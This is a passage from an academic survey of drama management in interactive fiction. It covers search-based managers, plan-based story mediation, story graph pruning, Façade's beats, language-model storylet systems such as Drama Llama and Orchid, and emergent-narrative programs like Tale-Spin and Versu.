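A story can vary between playthroughs without the player having any say in it. In 2008, Nelson and Mateas returned to the dispute in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* and counted how often each manager intervened when it had the synthetic actions. In a story with 16 plot points, the score-maximizing manager and the distribution-matching one each took an average of about 15 actions. The distribution-matching manager varied the story but still forced each player through it. Nelson and Mateas call this no improvement in agency. Agency requires that the story change when the player acts differently, but a random manager may change it even when the player acts the same way. This can also hide the effects of choices from a player who replays the game to discover them.

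They blamed the evaluation function that both managers shared. The choices feature made up 15% of its total weight. When they raised the feature's weight to 50%, each manager's interventions dropped to about 5 per playthrough.

The change is easy to make once someone has seen the problem. Nelson and Mateas anticipated it in 2005 and included a feature to prevent it, but at a weight of 15%, the other features could outweigh it whenever the manager had enough power. Average scores were high because the manager was doing what the function rewarded, and people found the problem by examining the stories and counting the interventions. The 2005 sampling search had probably concealed it because that search couldn't raise the score far enough to exploit gaps in the scoring function. A stronger optimizer can exploit those gaps, so it needs a more carefully written objective.

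The 50% figure also has no special standing, because no players helped to choose it. The choices feature also counts three trivial errands as more freedom than two serious dilemmas. Weyhrauch's *Tea for Three* used a different measure, options, which tracks twelve goals that a player might care about. One is to talk to George about the new will, which becomes active when the player finds a note mentioning it. The options measure is closer to what people mean by agency, but an author has to identify every goal by hand, whereas a program can compute the choices feature.

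The 2008 experiments also partly restored the case for search. A search that ran in the background for a minute between plot points produced almost the same distribution of scores as the TTD-MDP method. The 2005 version had two seconds per decision. Nelson and Mateas still see a use for target distributions when the spread itself is the goal. For example, a museum guide might want to send visitors along different routes to avoid crowding.

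### How much work a manager saves the author

A drama manager that improves stories isn't much use if ordinary scripting could do the same with less effort. In *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009) define authorial leverage as the power a tool gives an author to shape a good experience, relative to how complicated the tool is to use. Their test case was EMPath, a small *Zelda*-style adventure game in which the player must escape from a 25-room dungeon. The game had at most 10 plot points, and the manager could take any of 32 actions or do nothing.

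Game developers normally write triggers, such as "if the player has the flute but not the key, remove this note". Chen and colleagues recorded the manager's decisions in 2,500 simulated playthroughs and trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to reproduce them. Each path through the tree corresponds to a trigger an author could have written by hand. A tree with 17 nodes did only slightly better than no manager. The tree that best matched the manager had 70 nodes, which is a lot of logic for such a small game.

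They then enlarged the game to 18 plot points and 62 actions. They estimated that an author using triggers would have had to make hundreds of edits. With the drama manager, the author described 8 new plot points and 29 new actions in a few lines each. For example, the entry for finding a sword gave its quest, the clues that should come before it and its position on the map.

The manager also achieved its scores without forcing a handful of plots. In 50,000 simulated runs of the small game, the tree that best matched it produced more than 6,000 different stories. The smallest tree produced over 14,000, but they were worse by the author's measure.

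Chen and colleagues compared programs rather than working authors, and the size of a tree is only a rough guide to how much effort it takes to edit. They also started with a working evaluation function, and the *Anchorhead* experiments suggest that writing such a function is a large part of the work.

### Tests with human players

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated players who choose at random unless given a hint. In 2010 Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, in *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, tested an expectimax manager on 22 people. Each played a shortened *Anchorhead* once with the manager and once without it, in an order that varied by player. The manager combined rules such as thought flow with a prediction of which plot points the player would enjoy, based on ratings from earlier players who behaved similarly.

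The nine participants with little or no gaming experience benefited most, because hints got them moving when they were lost. One less experienced player asked "Can I quit the game?" while playing without the manager. Experienced players found some hints too obvious, and a hint could spoil a puzzle that others had enjoyed solving unaided. One man tried to reach the same ending as in his first game and noticed the manager blocking him. He said he would play such games again if there were no denials.

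These findings come from interviews with a small group, and the researchers told participants which game had used the manager before asking for their opinions, which could easily have biased the answers. The predictions of what people would enjoy were also weak, since features of the players' behaviour, such as how quickly they acted, had almost no correlation with their ratings. Still, the study showed that how much a denial bothers people depends on whether they notice it and what they were trying to do. Simulated players could not have shown this, and the scoring function does not account for it because it gives a denial a fixed penalty.

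Human players also tried EMPath. In *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game*, Sullivan, Chen and Mateas describe a new feature, story density, which lowers the score when plot points come too far apart or too close together. To calculate it, the manager needed to estimate how many rooms a player would cross between plot points, so they had to give its player model a rough map of the dungeon. They reported preliminary signs that the manager improved play. In *Inventing the Future of AI for Games*, Chen says over 100 people tried the game, but adds that games small enough for a research group to build are often too small to show significant effects.

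### What free text does not supply

Sharma and colleagues say a manager like theirs needs a game that keeps an explicit history of events and an explicit story state, lets the manager read the current state, and gives it some way to influence the story. Their *Anchorhead* met these requirements easily because players chose from menus drawn from 52 possible actions. A service in which a language model writes the story may have only the transcript.

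An author could still write a list of plot points and have a second model read each new passage to identify which of them had occurred. That would recover part of the state, with some errors. But the list covers only what the author foresaw. If the heroine ignores the safe and opens a bakery, no plot point occurs, so the manager records nothing. Nelson and Mateas noticed a mild version of this problem in 2008: players could wander for a long time without reaching a plot point, and the manager would do nothing. They suggested adding a reusable plot point for a lull in the action. This would register that the main story had stalled, but would miss any new story the player had started.

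The player model is even harder to replace. Assuming that players choose at random from the available plot points was crude even for *Anchorhead*, and a player who can type anything has no fixed set of next moves. Simulated players driven by a language model, like those in Elsewise, could provide estimates of what players will do, but someone would first have to check those estimates against real players.

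The manager's actions are also less reliable with a language model. In *Anchorhead*, a denial changes the game's code to remove the safe. Telling a language model that the house has no safe only makes a safe less likely to appear in the text, so causing and denying both become forms of hinting. If such an instruction failed in one playthrough out of fifty, no mixture of equally unreliable instructions could reduce the failure rate to zero.

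## Repairing a planned story when the player breaks it

A drama manager that scores possible futures makes bad stories less likely. A story planner has the stricter aim of keeping, at every moment of play, a complete route from the present state to an ending the author asked for. In narrative planning, the author supplies a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

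In a small story set in a castle, the author's goal is for the player to open a locked tower. A guard has the key and will hand it over once the steward gives the order. At the start, the guard is alive and the player has a sword. The guardroom door is open, and its bars are spaced widely enough to pass a key through.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward gives the order | guard alive | guard has orders | nothing |
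| Guard hands over the key | guard alive, guard has orders, guard has key | player has key | guard has key |
| Player opens the tower | player has key | tower open | nothing |
| Player kills the guard | guard alive, player has sword, door open | guard dead | guard alive |
| Player searches the body | guard dead, guard has key, door open | player has key | guard has key |

The planner's story is the first three rows in order. The other two are things the player could also do.

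### Causal links and exceptional actions

A planner of this kind also records why each step can happen. A causal link, written $s_1 \xrightarrow{e} s_2$, means step $s_1$ makes fact $e$ true and the later step $s_2$ needs it. The starting state counts as a step, so one link in the castle story runs from the start to the handover, and its fact is that the guard is alive. Another runs from the handover to the opening of the tower, and its fact is that the player has the key.

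*Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005) uses these links to classify every player action. Opening the tower is constituent because it is already in the plan. Chatting with the steward is consistent because it is outside the plan but breaks no link. An action is exceptional if it makes $e$ false after $s_1$ and before $s_2$. Killing the guard is therefore exceptional before the handover but consistent afterward, when no remaining step requires him to be alive.

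### Accommodation and intervention

Mediation means checking each player action against the plan and responding to exceptional actions, those that would break the plan, before they take effect. For example, the player might attack the guard before the steward has given the order.

The system can accommodate the attack by letting the guard die and planning again from there. The guard can no longer hand over the key, but his death meets the precondition for searching his body. In the new plan, the player takes the key from the body and opens the tower.

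The system can instead intervene by replacing the attack with a failure mode, an action that looks similar but has different effects. Here the blow misses, which has the same preconditions as the killing but changes nothing in the story world, so the guard is still alive and the original plan still works.

Replanning can take too long while the player waits. Harris's system therefore works out responses before play and stores them in a table that lists each exceptional action, the part of the story in which it would break the plan, and the response. A player can break the replacement plan too, so each replacement needs its own table. The result is a tree of stories that no author wrote by hand.

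Accommodation normally changes only future events. Robertson and Young, in *Modelling Character Knowledge in Plan-Based Interactive Narrative to Extend Accomodative Mediation*, also let the system replan past events that the player hasn't observed. If the player has never seen who carries the key, the system can decide that the steward has had it all along.

### Keeping the guard out of reach

Both responses come at the last possible moment. Harris imagines a player who besieges a castle, captures a nobleman and tries to kill him, but the sword misses every time. By then the player has put in a lot of effort, and the system has done nothing to discourage it.

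Proactive mediation acts before the player does, based on a guess about what the player intends. If the player seems to be heading for the guardroom to attack, the system can shut the door first. This blocks the attack, which requires an open door, but the guard can still pass the key through the bars.

Harris tested the idea on a spy story in which the author wants the player caught searching her boss's office. The player plans to use a master key to reach the power room and sabotage the lift, so that the boss never arrives. The program found five ways to save the ending:

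- The power-room door jams.
- A security guard stands watch there.
- The player's accomplice gives her a key that opens only the office.
- The accomplice waits until the boss is upstairs before handing over the master key.
- The boss takes the stairs.

On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, the program took 0.01 seconds to work out the delayed handover and 1.17 seconds to work out the stairs, which required the most replanning. But Harris gave the program the player's plan and left guessing it to future work. A wrong guess could shut doors on a player who only wanted to talk. Harris also concedes that the boss has no obvious reason to take the stairs.

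### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Even if an evaluation function gives the guard's death a terrible score, the guard still dies if the manager has no action that prevents it or if every alternative scores worse. A mediating planner allows a player's action only when it has a plan that can reach the author's ending from the resulting state. If the planner has a response to every exceptional action, that ending stays possible however often the player departs from the plan.

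A planned story can remain possible and still not happen, because the player has to take some of the steps. A player who spends the evening in the courtyard breaks no link in the plan but never opens the tower. An author who needs the tower open regardless would have to let the steward open it.

The guarantee also covers only what the author has modelled. If no action describes throwing the key into the moat, the planner cannot compute what that would break. Free text makes this harder because a program must first match the player's sentence to a listed action. Clerc and colleagues compare managers that reject unmatched proposals with managers that generate a new action for them. Even a closed list gets long. One benchmark story with four characters has 812 possible actions once the program has filled in every person, object and place.

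Sometimes the planner can't find a repair, such as when the player kills the guard and the only key sinks in the moat. Harris says that a system with no response can only let the plan fail or tell the player that the action is impossible.

The number of plans also grows quickly. If each plan has five exceptional actions and the system accommodates them all, it needs 625 plans for players who have broken the story four times. Interventions keep the tree of plans smaller because they preserve the existing plan. Searching for a single plan can also be slow. For *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, Senanayake and Ware (2025) ran exhaustive searches for up to three days on a computer with 512 GB of memory, but could complete them only to a depth of four to ten actions, depending on the story. Planners normally use shortcuts to search deeper, but these also fail when stories are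 long enough.

### When interventions damage agency

A player who notices that a sure hit has missed may stop trusting the game's other rules. Fisher and colleagues raise this concern about plan-based managers. Their study offers some evidence on it, using human game masters who controlled the other characters and could make the player's attacks and thefts fail.

Structure and freedom had a correlation of about 0.85 within each person's marks, in both roles. But one partner's marks had no clear relationship with the other's, so a game master could be pleased with a story that left the player feeling powerless. Players' sense of agency fell at some point in 13 of the 29 completed sessions.

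Those falls often followed an arrest or a failed action, but many players recovered quickly once they had another way forward. One player did not recover. Another character stole a key the player had bought, and when the player killed the bandit who had the crown, the guard took it before the player could. The player abandoned the quest, killed everyone, and gave freedom the lowest possible mark. The game master had meant the guard to be a rival, but the player never took up the rivalry. The game's rules allowed all of these setbacks.

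Fisher and colleagues had no comparison group without interventions, so they could not measure how much an intervention reduces a player's agency. But the cases suggest that what happens after the intervention matters a great deal. A player may forgive a missed blow more easily if the frightened guard then offers the key than if he carries on as though nothing had happened.

### Pruning the characters' choices

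Story graph pruning avoids interventions altogether by restricting the other characters instead of the player. A story graph contains every state the story can reach and every action that leads from one state to another. In *Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning*, Ware, Garcia and colleagues (2019) start with the whole graph and delete the other characters' actions until each has at most one action in any state. They never delete an action that depends on the player alone, but they may delete a trade, because the merchant can refuse it.

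Suppose the guard in the castle story sometimes walks onto a bridge, and if he dies there, the key falls into the moat. Pruning would keep the guard off the bridge without changing how the player's sword works.

In the game that Ware and colleagues built, the player must buy medicine for a sick grandmother. The game also has a merchant, a town guard and a bandit, with four locations and seven kinds of action. They left out actions that served none of the acting character's goals, and they limited how far characters could plan ahead and what they could hold beliefs about. The graph still had 388 million states, connected by more than a billion actions. Generating it took several days on a supercomputer with 1.5 TB of memory.

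They then removed needlessly long plans and pointless loops. When either the player or a character could make the next move towards the same result, they left it to the player. Otherwise the merchant might deliver the medicine to the door and leave the player with nothing to do. When a character had several reasonable options, they preferred the one that left more endings open, so the bandit would rob the player rather than kill them.

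About 20 million states remained. A final pass removed only ten more, all dead ends from which the story could never finish. They were easy to miss because the moves that lead to a dead end can begin any number of steps earlier. The finished game can always reach an ending, although the player's death counts as one. Pruning characters' actions cannot help if the player can reach a dead end alone, for instance by throwing away the only key.

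Twenty people, mostly computer science students, played both this version and one in which the characters acted mostly at random. Sixteen said their own actions had more effect on the story in the pruned version, and 18 said its characters tried harder to achieve their goals. The comparison did not test whether pruning preserves agency better than interventions do, since neither version used interventions. The random characters were more convincing than Ware and colleagues expected. Several players invented elaborate explanations for these characters' actions and enjoyed the "plot twists".

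Pruning rules can serve other purposes. *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning* (Fisher, Siler and Ware) describes a virtual reality trainer for police officers in which bad endings should occur only when the trainee's mistakes make them possible.

### Language models as planning heuristics

Planners handle large searches with a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain before the goal. Classical heuristics solve an easier version of the problem in which facts, once true, never become false, so the guard can still hand over the key after the player has killed him. The estimate is crude but fast to compute, and a language model that has learned from many stories might produce a better one.

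Senanayake and Ware tested this on 11 benchmark stories. They took up to 1,000 unfinished states from each, all with a known shortest distance to a goal, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to complete the story. They compared the length of its answer with three classical estimates of that distance, after rescaling each method to suit the story. The model beat all three on only one of the 11 stories.

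They also checked whether the first action each method suggested was one known to lead to a solution. One of the classical heuristics produces a rough plan, so they could compare it directly with the model:

| Story | Classical heuristic | Best language model prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *Space* | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| *Deer Hunter* | 87.1% | 69.3% |
| *Lovers* | 36.6% | 13.6% |
| *Hospital* | 49.6% | 9.2% |

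The model's best prompt won on three of the 11 stories. In *Lovers*, the model lost track of where people were and had them exchange gifts from different rooms. In *Hospital*, it wrote vague instructions such as "Treat Jones" without naming the treatment or the place, and when it had to use the planner's notation, it often got the structure of actions wrong. Without a length limit, its plans tended to be too long. Much stronger models now exist, so these results are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

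The model can also have a narrower job. *Large Language Models as Narrative Planning Search Guides* (Farrell and Ware) uses it to estimate which events are worth exploring first, while a planner works with actions that people wrote. *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) addresses the problem of the boss on the stairs. An earlier planner, Sabre, accepts an action only if it can find a further plan that explains why each willing participant would take part, given that character's goals and beliefs. The paper's new planner, Halberd, instead uses a language model to judge whether the action makes sense. Halberd still checks the preconditions itself, so a dead guard cannot hand over a key, whatever the model outputs.

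Sabre examined about 7 million possible steps in three hours to produce 25 stories. Halberd examined only about 4,000 to 5,000, but took five to 65 hours, depending on the model, and found 20 to 22 of the 25. It failed whenever the author set stricter requirements for a fantasy story about a dragon. Senanayake and colleagues point out that some endings become impossible to find if the model rejects a crucial action early on. Such a mistake can make the planner miss a repair that exists, though it cannot put an impossible event into the story.

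Readers said that 21% of the actions in Sabre's stories made no sense, compared with 32% in Halberd's, though they often disagreed about which ones. Other readers compared pairs of complete stories and chose Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times. No player interrupted any of these stories. The fastest version averaged about four seconds per step, so a search of a hundred steps would keep a player waiting for more than six minutes.

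## Selecting authored scenes and instructions during play

A planner that assembles a story from single actions can keep a player waiting for minutes. An older method avoids the wait by having people write whole scenes, including the dialogue, so the program only has to choose what comes next. Façade, Mateas and Stern's drama about a collapsing marriage, works this way. The player is an old friend visiting the couple, Grace and Trip, for drinks, and can walk around their apartment, pick things up and type anything at any moment. Grace and Trip answer in recorded speech, and a session lasts about 20 minutes.

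### Façade's beats

The smallest unit of drama in *Façade* is an exchange of one to five lines between Grace and Trip, lasting a few seconds. Mateas and Stern say in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* that they wrote about 2,500 of these exchanges. Roughly two-thirds belong to 27 beats, scenes built around one topic or event, such as an argument over redecorating. Most of the rest are reactions that can interrupt almost any beat, for example when the player mentions divorce or picks up the wedding photo.

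Each beat has a default sequence that plays if the player does nothing. If the player interrupts a step before its point has come across, the program plays the reaction to the interruption and then returns to the step, often with a line such as "So, I was going to say, about Italy...".

When a beat ends, the drama manager chooses the next one from the unused beats whose preconditions hold. It looks for the beat whose effect on tension best matches an arc that Mateas and Stern drew in advance. The arc rises to a crisis and a climax, then falls. Weights and priorities also affect the choice, so the manager can favour topics the player has raised. The program keeps scores for things like whose side the player seems to be on and how much Grace and Trip have learned about themselves. The final scores determine which of five endings plays.

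The 27 beats can occur in thousands of orders because most of them don't depend on one another. Mateas and Stern concede, however, that few of these orders differ meaningfully.

One session shows at most a quarter of the material. In 2005, Mateas and Stern estimated that the authoring alone took about three person-years. In a later comment on Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.6*, Stern gave a lower figure of under two person-years, out of six for the whole project. The project took five calendar years.

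### Open input and closed output

Players can type millions of things, and Façade has no recorded reply to most of them. It therefore uses hundreds of hand-written rules to reduce each input to one or more of about 30 discourse acts, such as agreeing, criticising, flirting or referring to a topic. It then uses a second set of rules to interpret those acts based on the current point in the story.

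*Writing Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2008) illustrates this with a beat in which Trip offers the player a martini. If the player types "sure, a martini sounds great", the first set of rules labels this as agreement. At this step, the beat recognises only five kinds of answer: agreeing with Trip, disagreeing with him, asking for a fancy drink, asking for a plain one, and not really answering. "Thanks" and a hug also count as agreeing with Trip. The next step opens with the line for agreement, in which Trip says "Good choice!", and Grace objects and suggests juice or mineral water. If the player brings up sex instead, which fits none of the five, the program inserts a general reaction to that topic, and Trip then resumes with "About those drinks…".

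Grace and Trip can therefore say only what Mateas and Stern wrote, whatever the player types. Wardrip-Fruin quotes a session in which a player pretended to be a zombie and said nothing but "Brains!" When the player answered the telephone, Trip's mother decided she had the wrong number, and the drama continued. Façade generates sequences but not sentences, as Mateas and Stern put it, so anyone worried about its content could listen to every line before release.

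Checking the lines cannot show whether they will suit what a player has just typed. For example, Trip's chatter about martinis would be in poor taste if the player had just mentioned giving up alcohol and the rules had missed it. Mateas and Stern themselves estimate that players get an immediate and specific response, with real control over the conversation, only about 25% of the time. The response is partly satisfying another 40% of the time and shallower still 25% of the time, and there is little or no reaction the remaining 10% of the time.

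### How players explained the misunderstandings

In *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama* (2007), Mehta, Dow and colleagues studied what happens when the program misinterprets the player. Twelve people each played three times, using a different interface each time. The researchers checked how the program had interpreted every input, then showed players video of odd moments and asked how they had interpreted them.

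The program read 73% of inputs correctly. It chose the wrong discourse act for 9%, found no meaning in 7% and produced contradictory acts for 3%. Typing problems accounted for another 5%.

Players often worked these errors into the story. When Trip complained that one player kept talking about Italy, the player concluded that "something atrocious must have happened there". Vague replies such as "Yeah… As I was saying…" also worked well, because players assumed that Grace or Trip was avoiding the subject.

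Other mistakes were harder to explain away. When a player suggested that the couple talk in private, Grace took this as an accusation that she was "not communicative". The program had matched the remark to the nearest available topic, and Grace's reply made the poor match obvious. Players reacted most strongly when a character took their words to mean the opposite. This happened when the rules detected both a positive and a negative act, because the program is designed to choose the negative one for drama. Mehta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, ignoring contradictory readings, since players coped much better with not being understood than with being misunderstood.

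The interviews covered only moments that a researcher had picked out as odd, so they cannot show how often players repair an error this way. They do show that a bounded system can hide many of its limits if its characters have a plausible reason to change the subject. Grace and Trip are so self-absorbed that ignoring a guest seems natural, but similar behavior would be harder to excuse in a patient tutor or a helpful shopkeeper.

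### Storylets with conditions in plain language

Storylets are a looser form than Façade's beats, which need a tension arc and carefully written transitions. *Drama Llama* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a storylet as having three parts: a condition for when it may appear, the content the player sees, and any effects on the stored game state. For instance, a storylet in a drinks scene might require that the player has a glass and that tension is low, contain a barbed remark from Grace, and raise the tension by one.

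A storylet has no fixed place in a sequence, so an author can add one without rewriting the others. But the conditions for selecting storylets can take more time to write and debug than the story itself, and players are still limited to what the storylets cover. A language model can help with both problems by letting authors write conditions in ordinary language and by improvising what happens between storylets.

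Drama Llama, a system built by Sun and colleagues, uses a language model to write the characters' lines. After each line, the program gives the model the script so far and asks whether a condition written by the story's author has been met, such as "Has Sepideh noticed Byron withdrawing from the conversation?" The model must answer YES or NO. If it answers YES, the program adds a stage direction to the story exactly as the author wrote it. The first time this condition is met, Sepideh raises her voice to ask whether Byron is okay. If it is met again, she angrily suggests that he go upstairs to rest.

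The program checks conditions in the order the author chose and stops at the first one that returns YES, which keeps each step to about three seconds. By contrast, Elsewise, the authoring tool with charts of possible playthroughs, checks all of its rules at the end of each round.

### One player input in Dramamancer

Dramamancer, a later system from several of the same researchers, gives the model more freedom in how it presents an authored moment. In *An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that the model judges whether a storylet's condition has just been met. If so, the software adds an authored instruction to the model's context window. The software can also carry out effects itself, such as changing the scene, removing a character or starting the next act.

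An author can also write a fallback storylet, which fires if no other storylet has fired for a set number of turns. This covers the lulls between plot points, when Nelson and Mateas's drama managers did nothing. Drama Llama had no fallback storylet, though Sun and colleagues planned to add one.

Suppose an author rebuilt Façade's drinks scene in Dramamancer. One storylet might have the condition "the player accepts a martini" and the instruction "Grace mocks Trip for showing off and offers the player juice". The player again types "sure, a martini sounds great".

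*Design Techniques for LLM-Powered Interactive Storytelling* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the model two requests. The first contains the story so far and the conditions for the current scene, and the model lists the conditions that are met. The second is for the next line of the story. In it, the software includes the matching instruction and directs the model to work the authored outcome in naturally, over several lines if necessary, and to respond closely to the player's latest words.

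Trip might now praise the player's taste with a line nobody wrote in advance, and Grace might answer with a joke that suits the conversation. She might also reveal that Trip worked as a bartender in college. In Façade, this is one of the secrets that can come out only after the tension has risen, but in the rebuilt scene, the model could reveal it at any time if the author had put it in Trip's character description.

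If the player gives a less predictable answer, such as "I'd love one, but I'm driving", the model can easily have Trip offer a soft drink, whereas Façade's rules might not have handled the reply. But the software still has to determine whether the player accepted the martini. If the model classifies the reply as a refusal, Grace's outburst does not happen yet, and the author may need a fallback to trigger it.

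### Orchid's stages and thresholds

Orchid uses a state machine, a chart of stages connected by arrows, each with a condition for moving on. *OPEN-THEATRE* (2025) imposes a similar order with scripts of successive scenes. In the first version of Orchid, the language model alone decided when to move to another stage. *Orchid-Creator* (Wu, Kumyol and colleagues, 2026) made the decision stricter by splitting it into two steps. A model reads the story and fills in variables, such as the number of questions the player has asked, and then ordinary code compares them with thresholds set by the story's author. In the paper's example story, the opening stage ends after the player has asked five questions.

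The comparison is exact, but the number comes from a model and may be wrong. Miscounting a question would only make the stage end a little early or late, but a wrong answer to a true-or-false question could send the player down the wrong branch.

Each stage also has its own instructions and background material, which limits the information available to the model. If the author introduces Trip's old job only in a later stage, the model cannot reveal it earlier, although it might invent some other secret. Withholding information this way is more reliable than instructing the model not to reveal it.

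### What authors and players reported

Wang and colleagues say that dozens of authors have used Dramamancer, but they report no user study. The other two systems have small ones:

| System | Participants | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Drama Llama | 6 experienced authors, each writing two stories | Most approved of the pacing, but only 3 found original thought in either story |
| Orchid-Creator, first study | 8 authors | Variables scored 4.5 out of 5 on average, while coherence was among the lower-rated items |
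| Orchid-Creator, comparison | 20 people, 19 included in the ratings | Better than Twine and AI Dungeon for defining a structure, with no significant difference in coherence |
| Orchid-Creator, festival | 23 players of one artist's story | 15 found it creative and surprising, and 11 found it coherent |

In the Drama Llama study, six authors judged their own stories, one of which used Façade's premise of a friend caught in a couple's argument. Three complained of clichés. One said the detection of triggers "did not work as expected" and that keeping the triggers consistent took attention away from the rest of the story.

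In the Orchid-Creator comparison, participants made a story with each tool. Twine requires a person to write and link every passage, while in AI Dungeon a language model narrates freely. Participants felt that Orchid-Creator and Twine both gave them more control than AI Dungeon, but there was no measurable gain in coherence. At the festival, fewer than half the players found the story coherent, even though the artist had spent months on it and adjusted it nearly 20 times. One stage required the model to do so much at once that the artist had to split it into smaller stages.

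### Misjudged conditions and missed instructions

When Façade misreads an input, it plays the wrong recorded line. A language model may misjudge whether a condition has been met, and it may also fail to follow the instruction that the condition brings in. None of the papers on these systems gives a rate for either failure. Sun and colleagues asked their authors to mark whether each trigger had fired at the right moment, but report no accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues list both detecting events and realising their outcomes as things to evaluate.

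Even a low error rate could matter, because the program checks conditions so often. In Drama Llama's second task, stories averaged four triggers and about 25 lines, which allows up to 100 checks. If the model wrongly answered YES in 1% of them, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in 100 checks would be

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

A missed condition may do less harm than a false YES, because Drama Llama checks the whole script so far and can recognise the event on a later turn. A false YES is harder to undo, particularly when the trigger ends the story.

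Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* They turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories, each with a list of commitments: events that must happen, events that must come in a certain order, and conditions that must hold. Language models narrated the stories, another model played a difficult but plausible player, and further model prompts checked every reply. A run stopped at its first confirmed contradiction.

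Some of the checks resemble judging a storylet's condition. Three models checked stories narrated by GPT-4o mini and found broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41% of them. Their estimates of how far the plot had advanced differed more, averaging 17%, 11% and 8%. Part of that gap may arise because each checker also decided when its runs ended. Human experts who reviewed 100 results disputed only four, so most of the reported contradictions were real. But recognising a contradiction may be easier than deciding whether a scene has properly taken place.

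The results for following the author's plan are worse. The best narrator, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, kept only 42% of its stories free of detected conflicts for 20 turns. On average, every narrator fulfilled less than 14% of its commitments, partly because so many runs stopped before later events could occur. But with a cooperative player, GPT-4o mini completed 19 stories of 100 turns each without a contradiction, and none of them included every event the author required. More recent models may do better, and a storylet gives the model one instruction when it is needed rather than a whole film to follow.

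Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a memory system that summarised earlier events. The share of stories with broken commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored something the player did rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the summaries left out details of players' actions. Dramamancer's second request could create a similar conflict, since the generated line must both serve the author's outcome and respond closely to the player.

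An author can script a moment that must happen instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Drama Llama inserts its stage directions word for word, and Dramamancer can play prewritten dialogue or use code to change the scene. Once the condition is met, the player is certain to see that material, as in Façade. However, the model still writes the next line and may have the characters carry on as though nothing had happened.

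## Stories that emerge from simulated characters

An author can also rely on emergent narrative, writing the characters' needs and the rules of their world but no scenes. Tale-Spin, which James Meehan built in the 1970s to tell stories about talking animals, was one of the first programs to work this way.

As Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 5.2*, a Tale-Spin character starts with a problem such as hunger, and the program looks for a way to solve it. Each method has preconditions, and any precondition that doesn't hold becomes a new goal. A hungry bear who needs honey has to learn where some is, so he tries to persuade someone to tell him by asking, offering a trade or making a threat.

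In an early version of Meehan's program, Joe Bear asked Irving Bird where to find honey. Irving refused to say, so Joe offered to bring him a worm, and Irving agreed. Joe didn't know where any worms were, so he asked Irving, who refused again. Joe then offered Irving a worm if he would say where a worm was, and the two repeated this exchange forever. Every step followed from the rules, but the program didn't check whether Joe had already failed at the same goal, so Meehan had it keep a record of each character's failed goals.

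In another story, Henry Ant drowned in front of his good friend Bill Bird, because characters didn't notice each other unless somebody spoke. After Meehan fixed that, Bill could save Henry, but the story ended with "Gravity drowned." This happened because Meehan had represented gravity as a character that took hold of Henry and moved them both into the river, and no other character rescued it.

Improving the rules did not guarantee a better story. In one of Meehan's Tale-Spin examples, Arthur Bear believes a lie about where to find honey, trades a worm for information, gets mocked and eventually runs out of ideas. None of his plans could have worked, because nobody in his world knows of any food for bears and the program had no rule that let him look for some.

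### Social rules in *Prom Week* and Versu

Comme il Faut (CiF) is a later program that works out how characters should treat one another. In *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut*, McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2014) describe how it runs *Prom Week*, their game about 18 students in the week before a high-school dance. CiF records each character's traits and moods, their relationships and feelings towards one another, and everything that has happened so far.

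Some of CiF's rules are preconditions, which forbid a social move outright. For instance, two characters who are already allies cannot form an alliance. Far more rules carry weights, which make a move more or less attractive. For each pair of characters, CiF adds up the weights of the rules that apply and ranks the possible moves by their totals. It does a similar sum to decide whether the other character accepts.

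In one example, Simon has a crush on his friend Naomi. He recently embarrassed himself by mistaking her request for homework help for a romantic advance. Suppose the crush adds 5 to his wish to ask her out, the embarrassment subtracts 3, and his oblivious trait adds 3. The total of 5 puts "ask out" at the top of his list. Naomi is popular, and the rules for popular characters lower their interest in unpopular people, especially those who have just embarrassed themselves. Her total is too low, so she says no. Because the two are friends, CiF picks a version of the scene in which she lets him down kindly. People wrote that scene, and the program only fills in details such as names and past events.

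The player chooses among the five moves that one character most wants to make towards another, and can spend a limited supply of points to unlock others. McCoy and colleagues examined 263 playthroughs of Simon's story and found no two alike. Swapping two moves is enough to make a playthrough unique, though the order can affect what characters want later. Better evidence of player control is that people reached about 46% of Simon's goals and tried only 11 of at least 100 possible opening moves, which suggests they were choosing with a purpose.

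*Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014), a system for text-based dramas, goes further in limiting what characters can consider. It places every action inside a social practice, such as a dinner, a conversation or a game of whist. A character can play a trump only while a card game is under way. This also keeps the number of choices manageable, because characters don't have to consider actions unrelated to the practices they are in.

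To choose a character's action, the program carries out each available one on the actual game state, scores the result against the character's desires, and then undoes the action. The character takes the action with the highest score. Brown, a rakish poet, enjoys annoying upper-class men and gets 20 points for each one who is displeased with him. A remark that would annoy three of them at once is worth 60 points, so he makes it unless something else scores higher.

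Good manners work through the same scores. Most characters have a strong desire to behave properly, but the player can insult the wine, and the other guests may disapprove, forgive the insult or throw the player out. However, a small change to one desire can disrupt many decisions. Versu had more than 1,000 actions and over 300 desires, and Evans and Short call adjusting them "difficult and unrewarding".

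Simulated characters in a murder mystery may behave sensibly and still not produce a murder. Each Versu episode therefore has its own story manager, which in a murder mystery makes sure that the victim dies and someone finds the body. The manager also starts a group activity after dinner, but it doesn't determine whether the guests play whist or listen to music.

### Pacing controllers

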